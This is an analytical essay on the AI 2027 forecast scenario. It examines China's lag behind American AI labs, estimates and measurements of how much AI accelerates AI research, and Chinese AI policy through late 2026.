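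Elo ratings show how this can happen. A model rated 30 points above another should win about 54% of their comparisons, which most users would hardly notice. Those 30 points amount to a lag of three months if the best American rating has been rising by 10 points a month, and six months if it has been rising by 5. A reader could reasonably call the gap closed in both cases.

Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks. On the mathematics test MATH-500, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% and OpenAI's o1 scored 96.4%, so neither could have beaten the other by much. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, R1's lead of 0.3 percentage points comes to one or two problems. State of AI Report notes that o1 was still better at some other things.

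The size of the gap also depends on the test. Axios reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), ranked second in the world for web development. The only model above it was Fable, which Anthropic had withdrawn from all users after the US government imposed export controls on it. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that Zhipu's latest model had closed the gap with the top American ones. Distillation could inflate such results. A model trained on another model's answers should do best on the kinds of task its developers asked about, and those are likely to resemble the popular tests.

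Estimates of the lag in months agree fairly well by comparison. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee on competition with China that the top Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. The estimates show no clear trend between May 2025 and August 2026, which fits the idea that leaks hold the lag roughly steady. But AI was still speeding up research only modestly in that period, so this is weak evidence about what would happen at OpenBrain's speeds in late 2027.

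#### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, while AI 2027's lag refers to what each company has internally. The two are related in a simple way:

internal lag = public lag + months the leader holds a model back − months the follower holds one back

Public comparisons understate China's lag only if American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their models. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, for example, a public lag of four months means an internal lag of six. Six months is also the lag AI 2027 gives for mid-2026, but nobody outside the companies knows the real waiting times.

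There is some evidence that they do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including the developers of the Firefox browser, who then fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A ranking of generally available models would have left out Mythos Preview. In August the AI Futures Project still doubted that any Chinese model was as good, which suggests a lag of at least four months, not counting the time Anthropic had used the model internally.

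Government action may make companies wait longer to release their models. After the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Axios suggested that American companies might become wary of showing their most capable models. But if companies are closely matched, as Lifland predicts, they would be under pressure to release theirs sooner.

Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought it quite possible that they had some that were "really, really good". An unreleased Chinese model would make the true lag shorter than the public one, just as an unreleased American model makes it longer. Stamos was not describing a particular model, so his remark is a reason for caution about the six-month figure but not much evidence against it.

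### AI 2040 and the lead

The team's next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), recommends sharing the kind of knowledge that OpenBrain tries to protect. It describes what the team thinks should happen, not what it expects. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check for dangerous work and see what values the AIs are being given.

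In an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that other companies and countries would naturally catch up if research slowed down and became transparent. He welcomed this, because he didn't want a few chief executives, or one president, to control all the most capable AIs. About 99% of AI compute is in datacentres large enough to declare, so a country that tried to race ahead in secret would have to use smuggled chips. The authors thought such a project couldn't keep up with the open ones.

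He also thought that Chinese progress "largely piggybacks on US progress", so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He therefore now favours regulating AI in the United States first and then inviting China to do the same. The committee in AI 2027 faces a different situation in October 2027, when DeepCent can keep improving its AI without further help from OpenBrain. DeepCent catches up by December, even though OpenBrain has slowed down.

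Both could be right, but about different periods. A follower that depends on American releases and leaks will run short of things to copy if the Americans pause, and will have to do more of the research itself. It could still catch up during the pause, but would find it harder to pull ahead. Once it has AIs that can do the research, as DeepCent does by late 2027, an American pause would slow it much less. Kokotajlo's argument for acting first is therefore stronger before AI takes over the research than afterwards.

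Sharing research would also mean deliberately giving up part of the American lead. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan attracts China by offering it algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. *AI 2040* itself puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at only 5% to 20%.

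## Whether AI would speed up AI research that much

Leaks might keep rivals within a few months of the leader, but a lead of that length would matter much less if AI sped up research less than AI 2027 assumes. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speedup multipliers mostly from small surveys and their own guesses.

### How the authors got their numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to work out how coding a hundred times faster could make research about five times faster. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant only doubles the pace.

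Kokotajlo and Lifland got from there to five by considering what else a lab could do with almost unlimited coding. The largest gain came from concentrating the lab's chips on one team. Suppose a lab normally gives its most important team 20% of its compute. Giving that team all of it would make the team only about 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would sit mostly idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant code, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and might go five times faster. They guessed that this would speed up the lab's research as a whole by 1.5 to 3 times.

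Running smaller experiments would multiply the speed of research by 1.2 to 2, and so would catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. More elaborate experiments would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. The authors then reduced the result by up to a fifth because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Together, these guesses gave a speedup of 5.8 times, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and the authors settled on 5.

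The same method gave a 417-fold speedup for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, so they turned to surveys. They first supposed that everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times as fast. Each person then has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of work. They estimated that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22% of its usual level, so research would go about 7 times faster overall. Employing 30 times as many researchers multiplies that speed by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. After a deduction for the researchers' lack of diversity, the total speedup is 26-fold, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

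Most of the uncertainty about compute is in the 22% figure, which the authors extrapolated from their rule of thumb that researchers with a tenth of the compute work at 40% of their usual pace. They polled six AI safety researchers, whose answers ranged from 20% to 100% with a median of 60%, then lowered the median to 40% because frontier research depends more on compute. With the other factors unchanged, 60% gives a multiplier of about 50 and 20% gives about 10.

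Kokotajlo and Lifland also had a more direct estimate. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies answered a similar question about having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to count only algorithmic progress and multiplied it by 2.5 because their AIs would match the best researcher. This gave 24, close to their other estimate of 26, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both include the same factor of 2.5.

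The five employees also guessed the separate gains from things like catching bugs and running smaller experiments. Multiplied together, these gains came to a factor of about 14, almost three times their direct answer. People may overestimate a total when they build it from many small improvements, as the authors did for the superhuman coder. If their figure is too high by the same proportion, the coder would speed up research only about twofold.

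#### Beyond the best human

The later milestones have no human examples to ask about, so Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare a company full of its best researchers with one full of its median researchers. Counting only research taste, the median answer was that the better company would progress 3.25 times as fast. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such jumps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, this raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 for artificial superintelligence raises it to 2,000.

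This assumes that better taste keeps helping above the human range. The authors argue that the gap between good and excellent researchers is large and shows no sign of levelling off near the top, and that humans are probably not close to the limits of intelligence. They think taste alone could eventually improve a thousandfold. The argument makes some improvement likely, but we can't tell how much from eight opinions about human researchers.

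### Whether more research labour can replace compute

Steve Newman examined these assumptions in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. He accepted that AI tools would speed up research but thought a fivefold gain from the superhuman coder would be hard to achieve. Engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, so an AI that did 80% of their work would need a much wider range of skills than AIs had at the time. He argued that even such an AI would fall well short of a fivefold speedup, because progress also depends on chips and data.

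The authors' own rule of thumb supports him. Researchers who work five times as fast with the same chips have a fifth as much compute for each hour's worth of work, and under that rule they make progress only 2.6 times as fast. For a fivefold speedup, they would have to work 14 or 15 times as fast, so AI would have to do about 93% of their work. The superhuman coder could still produce a fivefold speedup, but only if it also got much more out of each experiment.

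A general form of this objection is Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. On this argument, if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments. Experiments ten times as valuable would bring ten times the progress, even if each took as long to run as before.

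This is a good answer for August 2027 and later, when OpenBrain's AI has better taste than its human researchers. It helps less in March, because a superhuman coder needn't have good taste. In the authors' central case, its taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. The bottleneck objection is therefore strongest at the start of the acceleration. Newman also points out that companies have to build the superhuman coder without the dramatic help from AI that is supposed to come afterwards.

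He also worked out what the highest multiplier, which he took to be 2,500, might involve. An AI could reach it by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and needing only a twenty-fifth of the compute. He thought any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

Developers also learn some things only when a system is used in the world. Waymo's driverless cars once filled a rented car park in San Francisco at night and began honking at one another, which nobody on the development team seems to have foreseen. AI 2027 leaves little time for such discoveries. This is a serious problem for its forecast of superintelligence at every cognitive task, including running businesses and doing biology. It matters less for AI research, because most of those experiments run on the lab's own chips.

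In economists' terms, much of the disagreement is about whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a lab with a fixed number of chips can keep speeding up by adding AI researchers. If they are strong complements, like cooks and ovens, extra researchers soon have too few chips to work with. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, every tenfold increase in researchers' speed makes progress four times faster, with no ceiling. A poll about having less compute can't confirm this, because none of the respondents had ever worked with thirty times as much labour as usual.

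Lifland told AXRP that in his newer model, even infinitely fast coding would speed up research only about 15 times. Research taste has much more room to grow in that model because it multiplies the value of compute. A lab with taste five times as good learns five times as much from the same chips. The case for multipliers in the hundreds therefore depends on AI developing far better taste than any human's. The authors point out that AI companies already pay their top researchers enormous sums, which they would be unlikely to do if only chips mattered.

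### Diminishing returns

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a rule in which the value of AI's research labour doubles r times each time the total research done so far doubles. Better AI outpaces diminishing returns if r is above 1, in which case each doubling takes less time than the last, even with no new chips, whereas each takes longer if r is below 1.

Their estimates imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff, guessed 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. He gave a 50% chance that fully automating AI research would fit three years of ordinary AI progress into one. Erdil and Barnett, in work for Epoch AI, thought r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data. They expected any explosion to die down before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

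Kokotajlo and Lifland think these lower figures miss some of the progress. Davidson mainly measured how much less compute modern algorithms need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a modern AI, which might be an impossible amount. They suggest that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best computer. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but they think that is too little. They have a point, but their comparison makes r hard to measure, since nobody can run ten-year-old algorithms at the scale it needs.

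#### Corrections to the timelines forecast

The clearest mistake in AI 2027's forecasts was to treat a multiplier of 2 as a lasting doubling of the pace of progress. That mistake was in the forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The takeoff forecast avoids it by dividing the time humans would need by the speedup, so three years of human work at five times the speed takes three-fifths of a year, however hard the work is.

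The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, found another problem in the timelines forecast. Its formula has AI's contribution rising smoothly from a multiplier of 1.1 in 2025. Extended back to 2022, the formula implies that research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters thought AI had sped it up by only 3% to 30%. Without these early speedups, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was about four years later. Lifland told AXRP that he had changed the model in response to some of titotal's points, but he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

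Both problems affect when the rapid acceleration starts. They don't show that the multipliers of 25 and 250 are wrong, though they are a reason to be cautious about the authors' other guesses.

#### The condition for accelerating growth

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model treats coding and research taste separately, includes experiment compute, and lets the chip supply grow. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland used two numbers, M and beta, to explain the model's condition for an intelligence explosion.

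Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. When it rises tenfold, the AIs' better taste multiplies the company's research effort by 10 to the power M. But the next tenfold gain is harder, requiring the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 10 to the power beta. Progress keeps accelerating if M is greater than beta.

A small difference between M and beta decides whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose M is 1 and beta is 0.8. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, research goes 10 times faster, but the next tenfold gain needs only 6.3 times as much research, so it takes 63% as long as the last one. If M is 0.8 and beta is 1, research goes 6.3 times faster but the next gain needs 10 times as much, so it takes 58% longer.

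The team estimated beta from the history of AI progress. It estimated M from the gap in taste between median and top researchers and a guess about how quickly AIs would cross that gap, based on how quickly they had crossed similar gaps in other fields. Lifland said almost nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves, although he considered it the most important number for a fast takeoff.

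The team's median estimates don't meet the condition. If only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's research speedup would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the original takeoff model each took about 30% less time. But the estimates were very uncertain. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the original model. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, as it does in the scenario, the share with such a sharp speedup was about twice as high, at about 35%.

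The model also gave much smaller speedups before the superhuman coder. With median settings, it moved that milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. Weaker early speedups accounted for about two of those five years, partly because the old model had a bug. Counting experiment compute added about one year, slower growth in compute and staff added another, and changes to other estimates added the last. Kokotajlo called it the best model available but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines.

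### The forecasts in 2026

The forecast dates soon moved closer again. The newer forecasts are for an automated coder, a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They judged that events were progressing about 65% as fast as in AI 2027.

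In August, AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90%. It also tried a simpler forecast based on how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months and put the automated coder in spring 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as one reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the automated coder would come in late 2027. By November, the project again expected the intelligence explosion in 2027.

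In August, the team revised its takeoff forecast in both directions. Early tests suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 had about as much research taste as human experts on tasks with checkable answers, so Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. But the team also began to count the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Another forecaster on the team gave a 25% chance that, because of overlooked delays, it would take at least six months to get from an automated coder to an AI as good as top experts at almost everything.

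### Speedups measured so far

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has run the most careful trials of AI coding tools. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026).

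Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on the same question. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's research directly, using about 15 interviews and internal data on Anthropic's models, compute and staff. It published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

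The table gives results as multiples of the pace without AI, except the last row, which compares Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace. A figure below 1 means AI slowed people down.

| Study | Date | What it compares | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | Early 2025 | Time per coding task | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | Time per coding task | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
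| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | Time per coding task | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Survey of technical workers | March 2026 | Workers' estimates of the value of their output | 1.4 to 2 |
| The same survey | March 2026 | Workers' estimates of their speed | 3 |
| Anthropic staff survey | September 2025 | Employees' estimates of their productivity | 1.25 |
| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | Employees' estimates of their productivity | 4 |
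| Assessment of Anthropic | October 2026 | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | 2 (1.1 to 2.9) |

The second trial probably understates the gain. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

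The surveys, by contrast, probably overstate the gains from AI. In the original trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed. People can also finish many more tasks without producing much more of value, because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. This may be why the workers reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value.

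Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours. This shows some engineers are producing far more code, but not how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

Anthropic's fourfold figure has the same limitation. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described the survey behind it as "mostly capturing vibes" in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It understood the AI Futures Project's model to mean that researchers would have to work about eight times as fast to double overall progress. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, a true fourfold gain would make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.65 times as fast.

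#### Anthropic in October 2026

METR's assessment comes closest to measuring what the scenario describes, because it looks at how fast the models improve rather than how busy the staff are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

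The estimate is still rough. It falls from 2 to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to do best. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. On the other hand, METR takes no payment for its work, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

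Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that events were several months ahead of AI 2027. In the scenario, overall progress doubles in January 2027, when the multiplier for algorithmic progress reaches 3. A doubling in October 2026 would therefore be about three months early, but this comparison attributes all of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 80% of it, AI alone would have made overall progress 1.8 times as fast. The multiplier would then be 2.6 if algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, or about 2.1 if they account for three-quarters. Tadepalli's lower estimate, that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, would put the multiplier below 2.

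The figure may be higher, because METR's baseline (March 2024 to October 2025) already includes some help from AI, and because doubling the pace takes a multiplier of more than 2 if research has become harder, which is the reverse of the mistake in the timelines forecast. A multiplier of around 2 to 2.5 seems a reasonable central guess for Anthropic in October 2026, with a wide range on either side. AI 2027 has OpenBrain at 1.5 in early 2026 and between 2 and 3 around January 2027, so the scenario was roughly on schedule by autumn 2026.

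AI 2027 probably set the multiplier too high for early 2026. According to AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated in spring or summer 2026 that AI was making research labour 1.7 times as productive. By the rule of thumb, that gives a multiplier of just under 1.4. If these estimates are about right, the multiplier started lower than in the scenario and then rose faster.

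Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as at least twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who didn't work on Anthropic's assessment, argued that the company had already crossed it. She calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the measurements can't show whether it will. Critics such as Newman never doubted that AI would speed up research somewhat, and a multiplier of 2 is far smaller than one of 25 or 250.

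### A smaller multiplier with the same lag

If the multiplier is lower, the gap in research-years shrinks in proportion. At half the story's multipliers, OpenBrain's three-month lead in November 2027 equals 9 or 10 research-years instead of 18 to 20. If bottlenecks hold the multiplier at 10, that lead equals two and a half research-years, about what OpenBrain's two-month lead is worth in August. At a multiplier of 5, the three-month lead equals fifteen months of research.

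If the multiplier rises more slowly, a rival three months behind can be further behind in research-years but have AI closer to OpenBrain's. Suppose OpenBrain takes a year instead of three months to raise its multiplier from 25 to 250, because the step requires four times as much research. When OpenBrain reaches 250, the rival is between 33 and 48 research-years behind, more than in the story, because the whole step is longer. But the rival has completed much more of the step, so its own multiplier is somewhere between 77 and 141 instead of 25. OpenBrain's AI is then two or three times as useful for research as the rival's, instead of ten times.

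The length of the takeoff is therefore a better guide to the capability gap than the multiplier alone. In AI 2027, going from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, so a three-month lag is a third of the takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that his median for going from the automated coder to superintelligence was about two years, which would make the same lag an eighth. He thought there was about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more, which would make the lag a fortieth at most.

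Compute bottlenecks would also make China's lag grow faster. If researchers with a tenth of the compute work at 20% of their usual pace instead of 40%, a company with half the leader's chips works at 62% of the leader's pace instead of 76%, even with equally good AI. In August 2027, DeepCent's lag would then grow by almost 0.4 months every month, instead of a quarter of a month, though each month of lag would represent less research.

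## The objection that China is not running this race

In August 2027 DeepCent has half as many chips as OpenBrain, but only because the Chinese government has spent a year gathering them. Several China specialists doubt that Beijing wants to do this. They think its leaders care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching superintelligence first. If they are right, China should fall further behind than it does in the scenario. Their objection is therefore mainly to the close race and the pressure it puts on OpenBrain's committee.

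### What pooling is worth

The merged Chinese project has about ten times DeepSeek's compute, according to the AI Futures Project's figures. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule of thumb, it would do research two and a half times as fast as DeepSeek could alone. Larger Chinese companies would start from a better position. Dean estimates that the four biggest cloud companies averaged a little over 2% of world compute each in late 2024.

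Suppose one of these companies faced OpenBrain alone in August 2027, with AIs as good as DeepCent's but only 2% of world compute against OpenBrain's 20%. It would need a research speed of 10 to hold its lag steady and would manage only 4. Its lag would grow by 0.6 months every month, compared with a quarter of a month for DeepCent, and would reach 3.2 months in October. Even if OpenBrain then stopped completely, the company would need about eight months to catch up at 40% of OpenBrain's old pace. DeepCent, with its pooled chips, would need a little over three. OpenBrain takes about three months to rebuild its AI in the slowdown ending, so without Chinese pooling it could have finished the rebuild and kept a comfortable lead.

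The lag would probably also start out longer than two months, because a stolen copy of Agent-2 helps a company less if it can run only a fifth as many copies.

So far, pooling has mattered much less than this calculation suggests. Chinese companies have stayed within about six months of the frontier without merging, partly because methods leak. The pooling assumption becomes important once AI has taken over the research and China has lost its spies, since each lab then has to make its own discoveries.

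### Adoption before superintelligence

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China's General Secretary joins the race late. He has long preferred factories to software and distrusts software companies, and he commits only when hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. Evidence that China wasn't racing in 2025 is therefore consistent with the scenario.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that current methods would produce AGI, and that its top leaders hadn't made AGI a national goal. The leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Their policies aimed to supply computing power and data to small and medium-sized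 firms as well as large ones, which is nearly the opposite of AI 2027, where China sends most of its new chips to one site. An April 2025 law also promised private companies stronger rights, whereas in the scenario the state starts to nationalise their research a year later.

One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors extended the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, just before the scenario has China commit to the race. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It instead aims for AI use to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but only to say that China will explore its "development paths". The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose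 AI", so it may mean something less dramatic than the English one.

China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. On that view, a country benefits from using AI widely, and getting it a few months early makes little difference. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that more chips would produce AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argues that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have less reason to build a huge datacentre for language models.

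Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because people who believe in it may bring it about. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Neither article discusses AI 2027, but the warning fits the scenario's plot, in which the hawks persuade the General Secretary by pointing to a race already under way.

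### The scenario's Chinese readers

AI 2027 found a large audience in China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. More than 20 of these sources covered AI 2027, and those probably had over a million readers in total. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

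The original AI 2027 seems to be freely accessible in mainland China, even though one of its endings has a coup bring down the Chinese government. Chinese summaries of it were more cautious. About 60% mentioned competition between the US and China, usually in passing. AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, published a timeline that left China out. An earlier study of the first days' coverage attributed such cuts to self-censorship, and Duff also thinks individual writers and editors probably made most of them.

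Several readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, complained that the story was biased against China. The scenario has China wake up in mid-2026, and the blogger Liu Pangpang joked on Tencent News that it had surely woken up already.

Duff concludes that China has no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. A government that considered superintelligence a matter of national security would probably have blocked more foreign forecasts or told the press what to say about them. This supports the specialists only weakly, because most of the pieces had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, which may be too few to worry a censor, and because Duff published in May 2026, before the policy change in the story.

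### Signs of a race

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but points out that they had little money for it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison soon became outdated, because by October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

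Official support is growing too. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes talent, funding and policy support gathering around Beijing. This concentration probably helps ideas spread between companies in the city, though they remain separate and still compete for staff and chips.

A government can also support companies that want to build AGI without believing in AGI itself. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and American companies pursue AGI anyway. But in the scenario, OpenBrain can buy most of the chips it needs, while DeepCent gets most of its compute from other Chinese companies on government orders. The beliefs of China's leaders therefore affect the scenario more than those of America's leaders, at least until Washington also considers merging its AI companies.

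China's push to make its own chips is harder to interpret. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could legally buy, and attributed this to Chinese efforts to build a domestic supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government hoping to win a race in 2027 would presumably want every good chip it could get. Passing up H200s makes more sense for a country preparing to do without American chips in the 2030s. This policy should lengthen China's lag now and could shorten it later.

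Training on Chinese chips is at least possible. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware, although DeepSeek had earlier failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs had learned to work with scarce compute, but had to spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips.

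### The story and the end of 2026

The table compares the story with what had happened by early December 2026.

| In AI 2027 | In fact | Effect on China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| The best Chinese researchers merge into one collective | Dozens of companies compete | Longer, mainly once AI does the research |
| Over 80% of new Chinese chips go to one zone | No public sign of central allocation | Longer |
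| The state makes Chinese companies share ideas | Many publish their models voluntarily | Little change |
| China smuggles or buys what foreign chips it can | Smuggling continues, but there are few legal H200 orders | Longer now, perhaps shorter in the 2030s |
| Washington merges American labs in November 2027, in one ending | Three American companies lead separately | None yet |
| Chinese overtures fail in August 2027 | The two governments are already talking | None so far |

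The number of Chinese labs has been growing. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a "swarm" of dozens of companies with competitive models. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) reports that three more big names have joined them from other parts of the tech industry. Two of the startups, Z.ai and MiniMax, have listed in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). The nearest thing to DeepCent so far is Tencent's investment in DeepSeek, which links two of the companies that DeepCent stands in for but leaves the rest independent.

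Gul regards this dispersal as a strength because China would stay near the frontier even if one or two companies failed. That is a good reason to expect some Chinese company will always be close behind in ordinary times. But dispersal doesn't help the best company run more experiments, which DeepCent needs to do in late 2027.

A secret government project taking four-fifths of China's new chips should leave other companies short, but they have kept releasing competitive models. Some of them rent computing abroad, so this doesn't rule out a smaller secret project. As of May 2026, Transformer found no concerted government move to centralise compute.

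China has come closer to the AI 2027 scenario in sharing ideas, because many Chinese companies publish their models. This saves other Chinese labs from repeating the work, though it also helps foreign competitors.

New export rules could reduce this sharing. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it should have little direct effect on the lag. But if it made companies more secretive, Chinese labs would learn less from one another and the lag would probably grow. The draft suggests that Beijing increasingly sees AI as a strategic asset, although the commerce ministry said most of the technology would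 remain freely exportable. Controlling exports is also much easier than making rival companies hand over their chips.

American labs haven't merged either. Gul describes the frontier as a contest among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This fits the scenario, in which Washington only draws up plans for a merger in August 2027. But OpenAI alone already had at least as much compute as all of China at the end of 2025, so even if China had pooled all its compute, it might only have matched one American company.

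Beijing could still change its mind. Pooling China's AI resources takes about a year in the scenario, so a government that began in January 2027 would finish in early 2028, shortly after OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the race ending. A frightened government might move faster, and in the scenario the collective is already using almost half of China's compute soon after the decision. For now, China is about six months behind the scenario's schedule and shows no clear sign of starting.

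### Talks that started early

In AI 2027, China first sounds out American diplomats about arms control in August 2027. The real talks began about a year earlier. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a dialogue on AI just before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026. After the summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "AI Dialogue".

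Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. A working channel could still be valuable in a crisis like the arms build-up in the scenario's race ending.

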